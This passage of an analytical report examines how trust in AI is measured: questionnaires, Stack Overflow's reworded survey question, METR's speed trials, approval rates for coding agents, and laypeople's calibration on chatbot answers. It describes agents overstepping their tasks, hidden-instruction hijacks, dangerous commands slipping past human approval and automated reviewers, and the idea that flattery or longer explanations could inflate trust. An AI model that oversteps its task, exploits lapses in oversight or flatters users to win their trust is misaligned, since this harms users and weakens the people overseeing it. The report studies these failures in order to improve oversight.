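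These are very large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2 means about 98% of people who saw the good version gave a higher score than the average person who saw the bad one. Scharowski and colleagues report that system quality accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. Whether the system was a car or a chatbot made almost no difference to trust.

So questionnaire scores can reflect reliability, at least when people can see it. It was easy to see in these experiments, because any adult knows that 50 is smaller than 5,000, and the stories said outright that the recommendation had gone wrong. Most users get no such signal when a chatbot is wrong about a drug interaction or a point of tax law. The experiments don't show whether scores would fall in those cases, and there is little reason to expect it, since respondents can only report what they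 have noticed.

The results also suggest that the scores are more useful for comparing systems than for judging one system alone. A chatbot that answered every question correctly averaged only 4.57 out of 7, and a car that drove without fault averaged 4.10, close to the midpoint. A company whose product scored 4.3 could not tell from that number whether people were wary of a flawless system or rather liked a poor one. The score also depends partly on the respondent. Among people who read the same favourable story about a self-driving car, trust correlated at .67 with their general tendency to trust machines.

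Trust scores also vary with factors other than reliability. In one of the studies that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed, participants who received no information about an AI system's performance reported more trust than participants who received some, however the researchers framed it. In another, people buying health insurance online reported more trust when the AI's involvement was not visible. In a third, social influence raised perceived trust.

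The short form responds to poor integrity even though none of its three items mentions integrity. This may be a strength, as McGrath and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the items measure a general impression, good or bad. The dishonest assistant in the story also cost the reader money, so readers may have marked it down for the poor result. The form's alpha is .97, above the limit that Razin and Feigh recommend. With only three items, an alpha that high requires an average correlation above .9 between them, so they are nearly the same question. A researcher could not use the form to find out whether people trust a system they consider unreliable.

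### From scores to intentions

McGrath and colleagues then compared the scores with intention, as the acceptance studies do, by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". A statistical model that included short-form trust scores and the other predictors explained 85% of the variation in these answers in the performance study and 88% in the integrity study. Trust had standardised coefficients of .75 and .92, far larger than those of the other predictors.

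McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly because they had correlated well with intention in earlier studies, so they had selected for a high correlation, although they confirmed it with new participants. When two sets of answers agree this closely, it is also hard to argue that they measure different things. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues counted willingness to rely on an AI system's information as part of trust, while McGrath and colleagues count willingness to follow a system's recommendation as the outcome that trust is supposed to predict. Practically the same answer could therefore be counted as trust in one study and intention in the other.

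McGrath and colleagues say that intentions are a limited substitute for behaviour and that researchers should test the scale against what people do. Verí (2026) adds in *Beyond AI Literacy* that neither the full scale nor the short form gives direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

### When attitude and behaviour separate

The link between trust scores and behaviour looks much weaker. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so trust explained about 18% of the variation in what they did. This is far below the 85% and 88% above, though the figures are not directly comparable because McGrath and colleagues deliberately made their systems very good or very bad, which increases the differences between people.

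In the same experiment, people who trusted the system more made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A higher trust score could therefore be a bad sign if the goal is for fact-checkers to check the evidence. A later text with the same figures, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reinterprets the scale as "essentially measuring subjective reliance" instead of trust.

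In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed people's behaviour over a series of conversations. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance, like the trust scores in the experiments with good and bad systems, followed accuracy when people could see how accurate the system was.

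Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, describe people whose trust and reliance point in opposite directions. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems. Each pair had one explanation written by a human and one by AI, and some of the explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without authorship labels, then with labels that were accurate in one round and swapped in another. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and talked through their reasoning.

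The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who know the subject and where learners struggle. But they avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent or did not want to be a bother. They had little trust in AI, which they said was prone to making up facts and poor at mathematics, but they used it a lot. One said he could check the AI's answers privately, with nobody judging him, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Another said it was her only option at two in the morning.

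A sample of eight students from one discipline cannot show how common this pattern is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of their study habits. Some of what Pal and colleagues call reliance may also be adoption, since a student can open a chatbot every night and still check everything it produces. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, which gives the pattern some indirect support. But the human advisers were other participants rather than experts, and Jones and colleagues describe the difference as one of trust because they use "trust" to mean following advice.

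The students' reasons are plausible. If people use a chatbot because it is private and always available, improving its accuracy may raise their trust without changing how much they use it. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest addressing the reasons students avoid human help, for example by having the chatbot draft questions for them to take to a teaching assistant.

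## The Stack Overflow survey and its changed trust question

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large annual survey of software developers. In 2025, most respondents used AI tools, but only about a third said they trusted the accuracy of the output. In 2026, the company announced that "more than 87%" had some level of trust in it. Stack Overflow had changed the question and replaced the answer options, which probably explains most of the rise, though the tools had also improved and a different group of people had answered.

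### The 2025 figures

Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked developers how much they "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. The *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) reports its results under the same heading, with the same labels for trust and distrust, so the question was probably worded the same way.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
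| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 26.6% | 21.6% (the remainder) |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

This question is about accuracy, so it measures perceived trustworthiness more than willingness to rely on the tools. A separate question covered use. In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools, including 47.1% who used them daily. The 84% that Stack Overflow usually quotes also includes people who only planned to use them.

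The two positive answers for 2025 add up to 32.7%, which the survey results and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) round to 33%. But Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. These figures match the "somewhat trust" row alone with the decimals dropped, so they probably leave out the people who trust AI most. With both positive answers included, trust fell from 43% to 33%. The company later used both 29% and 33% in one paragraph of *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* (2026), an article about buying business software, without explaining the difference.

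The 2026 results list a third figure, 31%, as the previous year's level of trust. It doesn't match the 2025 total, and Stack Overflow does not explain it. It may come from Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which reported that distrust had risen to 46% "from 31% last year". If so, the 2026 announcement compares trust in 2026 with distrust in 2024.

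Stack Overflow's article on business software uses the low scores to argue that firms can hardly scale up AI tools that their engineers don't trust. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, similarly says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that the gap between adoption and confidence affects how quickly AI can scale. Stack Overflow sells companies human-verified knowledge as a remedy. Its own data fit the argument poorly, since use of AI rose while trust fell, although individual use is not the same as a successful rollout across a company. The article gives sounder practical advice when it tells buyers to ask vendors how they measure accuracy and what happens when the AI is wrong.

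### The 2026 question

In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked developers "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. The question no longer included the word "accuracy" or a rating scale. Instead, the 14,304 people who answered each chose one of six statements, which the table lists roughly from most to least trusting, with a running total.

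| Statement | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | 87.2% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | 99.5% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% | 100% |

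The 87% is the sum of the first four rows, or 12,476 people. There is no strong reason to stop there, since someone who does not trust AI for *most* tasks may trust it for a few. "Some level of trust" could therefore describe as many as 99.5% of respondents. A summary by the training company Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), opens with the 6.6% instead. Stack Overflow's commentary wrongly describes the largest group as people who trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks. The answer that group chose doesn't mention risk, and "low-risk" was a separate option.

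The new statements describe the conditions under which people would rely on AI. A developer who finds that AI-written code is often wrong, and therefore tests all of it, might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the statement about verification fits her best, and Stack Overflow counts it as trust. The survey would show her moving from distrust to trust although neither her opinion nor her behaviour had changed.

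A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If nobody's opinion changed between the surveys, and only the 19.6% of developers who highly distrusted AI in 2025 would have chosen one of the last two statements, then 80% would have counted as having "some level of trust" under the new question in 2025. The second assumption is a guess, but not an extreme one, since some people who highly distrust AI would probably also say they trust what they can verify.

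In 2025, DORA, Google's research programme on software development, also asked developers how much they trust the quality of AI-generated code. The answers listed in DORA's *Survey Questions* run from "not at all" to "a great deal", with no option for distrust. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 7% had no trust at all, 23% had a little, and 24% had a lot or a great deal. The remaining 46% presumably chose the middle answer, "somewhat". If every answer above "not at all" counts as some trust in AI, the total is 93%, compared with the 33% that Stack Overflow reported the same year. The two surveys had different respondents, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

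### Trusting only what one can check

The 48% who trust output they can easily verify are probably not describing trust. A developer who accepts code only after testing it has removed most of the vulnerability that the 1995 definition requires, as has the claims handler who checks every figure. The developer could treat code from an anonymous stranger the same way.

However, the statement is about output that people *can* verify, whether or not they do. Some may rely on AI more freely because a check is available, and then skip it. Checks also rarely remove all the risk. Tests catch the errors somebody thought to test for, and a developer who releases code that has passed them still depends on the AI for the rest. So the 48% probably includes people who trust AI to some degree and people who don't trust it at all, and the survey cannot separate them.

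The 16.3% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks are also a doubtful case, because they have little to lose. That leaves 22.9% who trust AI for many tasks, and only the 6.6% who include important decisions are clearly willing to rely on it when a lot is at stake. By that stricter count, the 2026 survey found less trust than the 2025 survey, although this comparison is no more valid than comparing 33% with 87%.

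The new statements are still more informative than a single rating, as long as nobody adds them up. "Somewhat trust" gives a manager little idea of what her developers do with AI output. The 2026 answers suggest that about half of them want an easy way to check it, and that few would accept it for an important decision. She could invest in automated tests or keep AI away from work that is hard to check. Relying on a tool only under suitable conditions is also close to what Lee and See meant by specificity in trust.

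Respondents decide for themselves what counts as easy to verify, and they may be wrong. In 2025, 66% named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Their answers about checking may also differ from what they do, for example when deciding whether to approve a coding agent's actions.

### Better tools and a different sample

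Some of the rise could be real, since coding tools improved a lot between the two surveys. The question about how favourably people view using AI tools at work is a better guide to changing opinion, because Stack Overflow altered it much less. The favourable share rose from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. Within it, "very favorable" answers rose from 23% to 32%, so favourable opinion became stronger. The unfavourable share barely changed, from 20% to about 21%.

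Favourability and trust are different measures, but they moved together when neither question changed. Between 2024 and 2025, favourability fell by 12 percentage points and trust in accuracy fell by 10. It would be surprising if trust had then risen by 54 points while favourability rose by 2. However, a single earlier comparison is weak evidence, and developers may have come to trust the tools more without liking them more, for instance because they feared for their jobs.

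The sample also shrank to 30,903 responses, from 49,009 according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The smaller size hardly matters, because even 14,304 randomly chosen respondents would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The larger problem is that the sample is not random. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions. If AI's keenest users have stopped visiting, the survey may be missing the people most likely to trust AI, which would have lowered the trust figure.

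Differences between countries show roughly how much a change in who responded could affect the overall trust figure. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. Respondents in Germany made up 8.6% of that year's sample. Replacing them all with developers in India would have raised the overall figure by only about three percentage points.

A change in who saw the question could matter more. Ardan Labs reports that 83% of the 2026 respondents use at least one AI tool, so 17% use none. Yet only 0.5% of those who answered the trust question chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", so most non-users apparently never answered it. It is unclear how many non-users answered in 2025. If all of them did and none trusted AI, trust among users that year was about 42%. Even in this extreme case, a gap of 45 percentage points remains.

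The wording therefore seems to account for most of the increase, but the data cannot show how much trust changed, or even whether it rose. Stack Overflow could have measured the effect of the wording by randomly giving half of its 2026 respondents the old question and comparing the two halves. The old question would also have continued the trend. The company knew that new options can shift results. A week before publishing the 2026 survey, it warned in *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) that a neutral option introduced in 2025 had redistributed the answers on accuracy. But the 2024 survey already had that option, and 26.6% of respondents chose it.

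### Perceived and measured speed

None of these questions can show whether developers judge their tools correctly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested one such judgement in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

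The tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026), which restates the result in its account of a follow-up. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The interval is wide, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but a 20% speedup is far outside it. Many of the developers kept using the AI tool after the trial.

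The trial measured speed, not correctness, so it doesn't show whether the tools deserved the low accuracy scores that Stack Overflow recorded at about the same time. It can also be reasonable to keep using a slower tool if it makes the work easier or more pleasant. But the trial undermines the assumption that skilled people who use a tool every day must know how well it works for them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of the people who used AI agents agreed that agents had increased their productivity. They may have been right, since they were not the people in the trial and did different work, but their agreement is weak evidence of it.

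The result is also old by the standards of this technology. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, written by a participant, said that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers were now an estimated 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

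METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble telling how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably got a bigger speedup from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot say how much bigger.

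Self-reports cannot easily fill the gap. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people estimated that the value of their work had increased by ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. To METR's knowledge, only the 2025 trial has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, and it had 16 participants using tools that are now out of date.

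## Approval rates in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer instead of only suggesting code. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. The user can approve the action, decline it, or switch on automatic approval. The software logs these choices, so its maker can calculate an approval rate without a survey, avoiding the wording problems that affected Stack Overflow's. But approval is a form of reliance, and people can approve an action for reasons that have little to do with trust.

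### How companies read trust from logs

GitHub, which sells a coding assistant called Copilot, recommends that managers who ask "Do developers trust Copilot's output?" look at trends in the acceptance rate, the percentage of Copilot's suggestions that developers accept. It says a rising rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". In its advice on trials, GitHub lists the rate among the figures that can help a company decide whether to buy more licences, but it also recommends collecting feedback from developers.

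A developer may accept a suggestion and rewrite it a minute later, so accepting it commits her to very little. Approving an agent's command can be a much bigger commitment, because the command runs immediately and may delete something.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this second kind of approval. The company analysed millions of interactions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from the interface through which other companies build products on its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only single actions in the interface data. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so an AI model classified it.

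Anthropic looked at how behaviour changed with experience among people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

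Anthropic writes that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It explains the interruptions by saying that new users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, presents the suggested increase in trust as fact.

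Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. Users with many sessions may also differ from users with few. The study appeared five months after the sign-up date, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before that, so the curve could rise even if no individual became more trusting.

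The interruptions are only moderate evidence of careful monitoring. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Turns with automatic approval may also contain more unsupervised work, so each one gives users more to interrupt.

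### Approval fatigue

Anthropic has published two figures for the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve. The earlier one, 93%, comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about a mode in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The article says that constant permission prompts lead to approval fatigue, "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

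*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. The company argues that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex, and it gave this as one reason for making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. In February, it had interpreted growing use of automatic approval as a sign of trust. The two statistics differ and both interpretations could be right, but neither follows from the logs alone.

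An approval rate of 97% could be correct, since most of the commands are probably safe and routine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, so these rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command. The 97% also excludes users who no longer receive prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

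### Four explanations for a rising approval rate

Suppose a company's programmers approved 93% of an agent's requests in spring and 97% in autumn. The table gives four possible explanations for the increase and the extra data that would support each. A planted error is a bad action that researchers insert deliberately, in a way that can do no harm.

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
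| The agent improved | It proposes fewer bad actions on a fixed set of tasks, and users still catch planted errors as often as before |
| Users learned which tasks suit it | Its error rate on the fixed set is unchanged, but it makes fewer errors on the tasks users now choose |
| Users moved to checking afterwards | They approve more bad actions but later undo them, so no more errors remain in the finished work |
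| Users stopped reading | They answer prompts faster, catch fewer planted errors and leave more errors in the finished work |

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and each has some evidence. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while Anthropic recorded that human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with the agent improving, although an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

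Evidence that users learn what to delegate is less direct. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to approve an action that only reads files, and 67.3% were less willing when a request did not fit the task. They evidently distinguished between requests, but the survey doesn't show whether they had become better at it.

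Many developers check the agent's work afterwards. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary.

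The same survey also suggests that many users approve requests without reading them carefully. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that close reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 3 of 16 agent users read prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

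Users who read an approval prompt may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Anthropic tested the last explanation with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and told them they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, declined it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode alone stopped 800 and the tester alone stopped 6. These figures imply that 110 got past both.

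The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but part of it may be because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most programmers, and real users may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, though the test suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

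*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without a software background, who did better. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unauthorised ones. Their overall approval rate works out at about 73%, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of action. Some of the unauthorised actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed. Without that action, the 40% falls to 32%.

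Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. These participants still approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, which suggests that fatigue was not the whole problem. Yan cautions that this comparison is not clean, since they saw only the prompts that their own rules had sent to them. All the groups reported feeling highly in control.

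Programmers can also miss mistakes when they check an agent's code afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

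In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often their checks could not have exposed the fault. For instance, they reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases their test revealed the fault and they failed to recognise it. Better programmers caught the fault more often, from 17% among beginners to 57% among the advanced, but these groups had only six and seven members, so the difference is uncertain. People with more experience of AI agents did no better, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may have developed sharper instincts for when to intervene.

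A clearer display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how a web-browsing agent shows users the steps it took. The 12 participants found errors faster with the new version, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

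### Approval as a safety claim

Companies often describe approval as a protection. Anthropic writes that asking users before running commands or changing files "keeps users safe". OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that "higher-risk actions should stop for review" when its coding agent is working, though OpenAI now gives much of that review to another AI model. Anthropic also reports that a human appears to be in the loop for 73% of the agent actions it sampled from other companies' products, and it treats that figure as an upper bound.

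The claim that a person approves each consequential action may be perfectly true and still offer little protection. It matters how often that person declines a bad action, and an approval rate cannot show this. Let *b* be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous actions that people decline, and *f* the share of harmless actions that they decline. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*

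The logs show the approval rate but none of the three quantities on the right. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and users approve 97%, the 30 actions they decline could include all, some or none of the dangerous ones.

| Dangerous actions declined | Harmless actions declined | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 97% |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 97% |
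| 0 | 30 | 10 | 97% |

If these users caught dangerous actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about nine of the ten would go ahead. But a high approval rate can sometimes disprove a safety claim. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous and users declined only 30 in total, at least 20 dangerous actions went ahead. A low approval rate doesn't prove that users catch dangerous actions either, since a nervous user might decline hundreds of harmless actions and still approve the dangerous ones.

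In February, Anthropic advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later test supports this advice for routine prompts. But the company benefits commercially when its agents stop less often. Weak results for approval also do not show that monitoring and later checks work better. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions directly.

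OpenAI measures usability and safety separately when it evaluates its automated reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approves 99.1% of the real requests it receives, which they treat as a measure of usability. For safety, they report the share of dangerous actions it declines, which was 90.3% for an overeager agent's harmful actions and 99.3% for several kinds of attack in which hidden instructions hijack the agent. The dangerous actions were synthetic, so the share declined could be lower in real use.

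## Medical advice that people trust whether or not it is right

The programmers who missed a coding agent's mistakes were working in their own field. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually cannot judge the answer, and may learn that it was wrong only after following it. This makes medical advice a hard test for trust scores. Trust questionnaires tracked accuracy well when a chatbot made an obvious error, claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000, but a wrong answer about a symptom can look just like a right one.

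### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgements, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

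The researchers recruited 300 members of the public, 100 for each of three experiments, and analysed the responses of 294. In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Question | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a valid response? (share answering yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Is it trustworthy? (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
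| Would you follow the advice? (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored a little better than the low-accuracy ones on all three questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Trustworthiness ratings differed by 0.20 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Scharowski and colleagues found a gap ten times as large when they used videos of a good and a bad chatbot. With only about 300 ratings of each kind of answer, Shekar and colleagues could have missed a small real difference, but evidently not one as large as the gap that appears when errors are obvious.

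Some of the "low accuracy" answers were not clearly wrong. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group, and doctors could choose "maybe" for information that was debatable or depended on the patient's situation. The doctors also knew they were judging AI. When other doctors judged answers without knowing the source, their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors. So the participants who accepted the "low accuracy" answers may have been less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

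The question about following the advice told participants to imagine that they were asking their own doctor, so their willingness to follow an answer may partly reflect their trust in doctors. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers with a source. People rated the trustworthiness of the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.55 when the label named a doctor and 4.10 when it named AI. This difference was more than twice the effect of accuracy in the previous experiment, but the label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers.

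The experiment tested whether laypeople notice medical errors. Current chatbots make far fewer of these errors than GPT-3 did, but a better model doesn't necessarily help people notice the ones that remain, which may be harder to spot.

### How far people overestimate a model

A trust rating has no correct value, so *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) instead asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Comparing these estimates with how often the answers were right directly tests calibration.

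The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from ten academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. For each question, participants read the model's answer and explanation, then gave their estimate.

The researchers also measured the model's own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so they used the probability it gave to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

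To score either kind of confidence, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence, for example putting all those between 80% and 90% together. In each bin they compared the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

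Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The "calibration gap" is the difference between the error in people's estimates and the error in the model's own probabilities.

A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

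| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, people's confidence | Calibration gap | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .160 | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .137 | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o mini | .141 | .165 | .024 | .781 | .593 |

The ECE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but on the multiple-choice questions people's errors were mainly overestimates. Some of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get a roughly even spread of model confidence, they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A participant who expected 85% accuracy would have looked overconfident despite being right about the model in general. This problem hardly applies to PaLM 2, which scored 50% on the selected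 questions and 51% on the full set. The AUC results, which are also less affected by it, show that people could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer the same but varied the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company could therefore raise trust in a chatbot by having it write longer explanations or flatter people.

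The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to match the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. People were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers counted only the cases in which such wording matched GPT-3.5's own confidence, people's calibration error fell from .264 to .150 and their AUC rose from .589 to .694. The researchers simulated this using existing ratings and tuned the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" on the same data, so the improvement might be smaller in practice.

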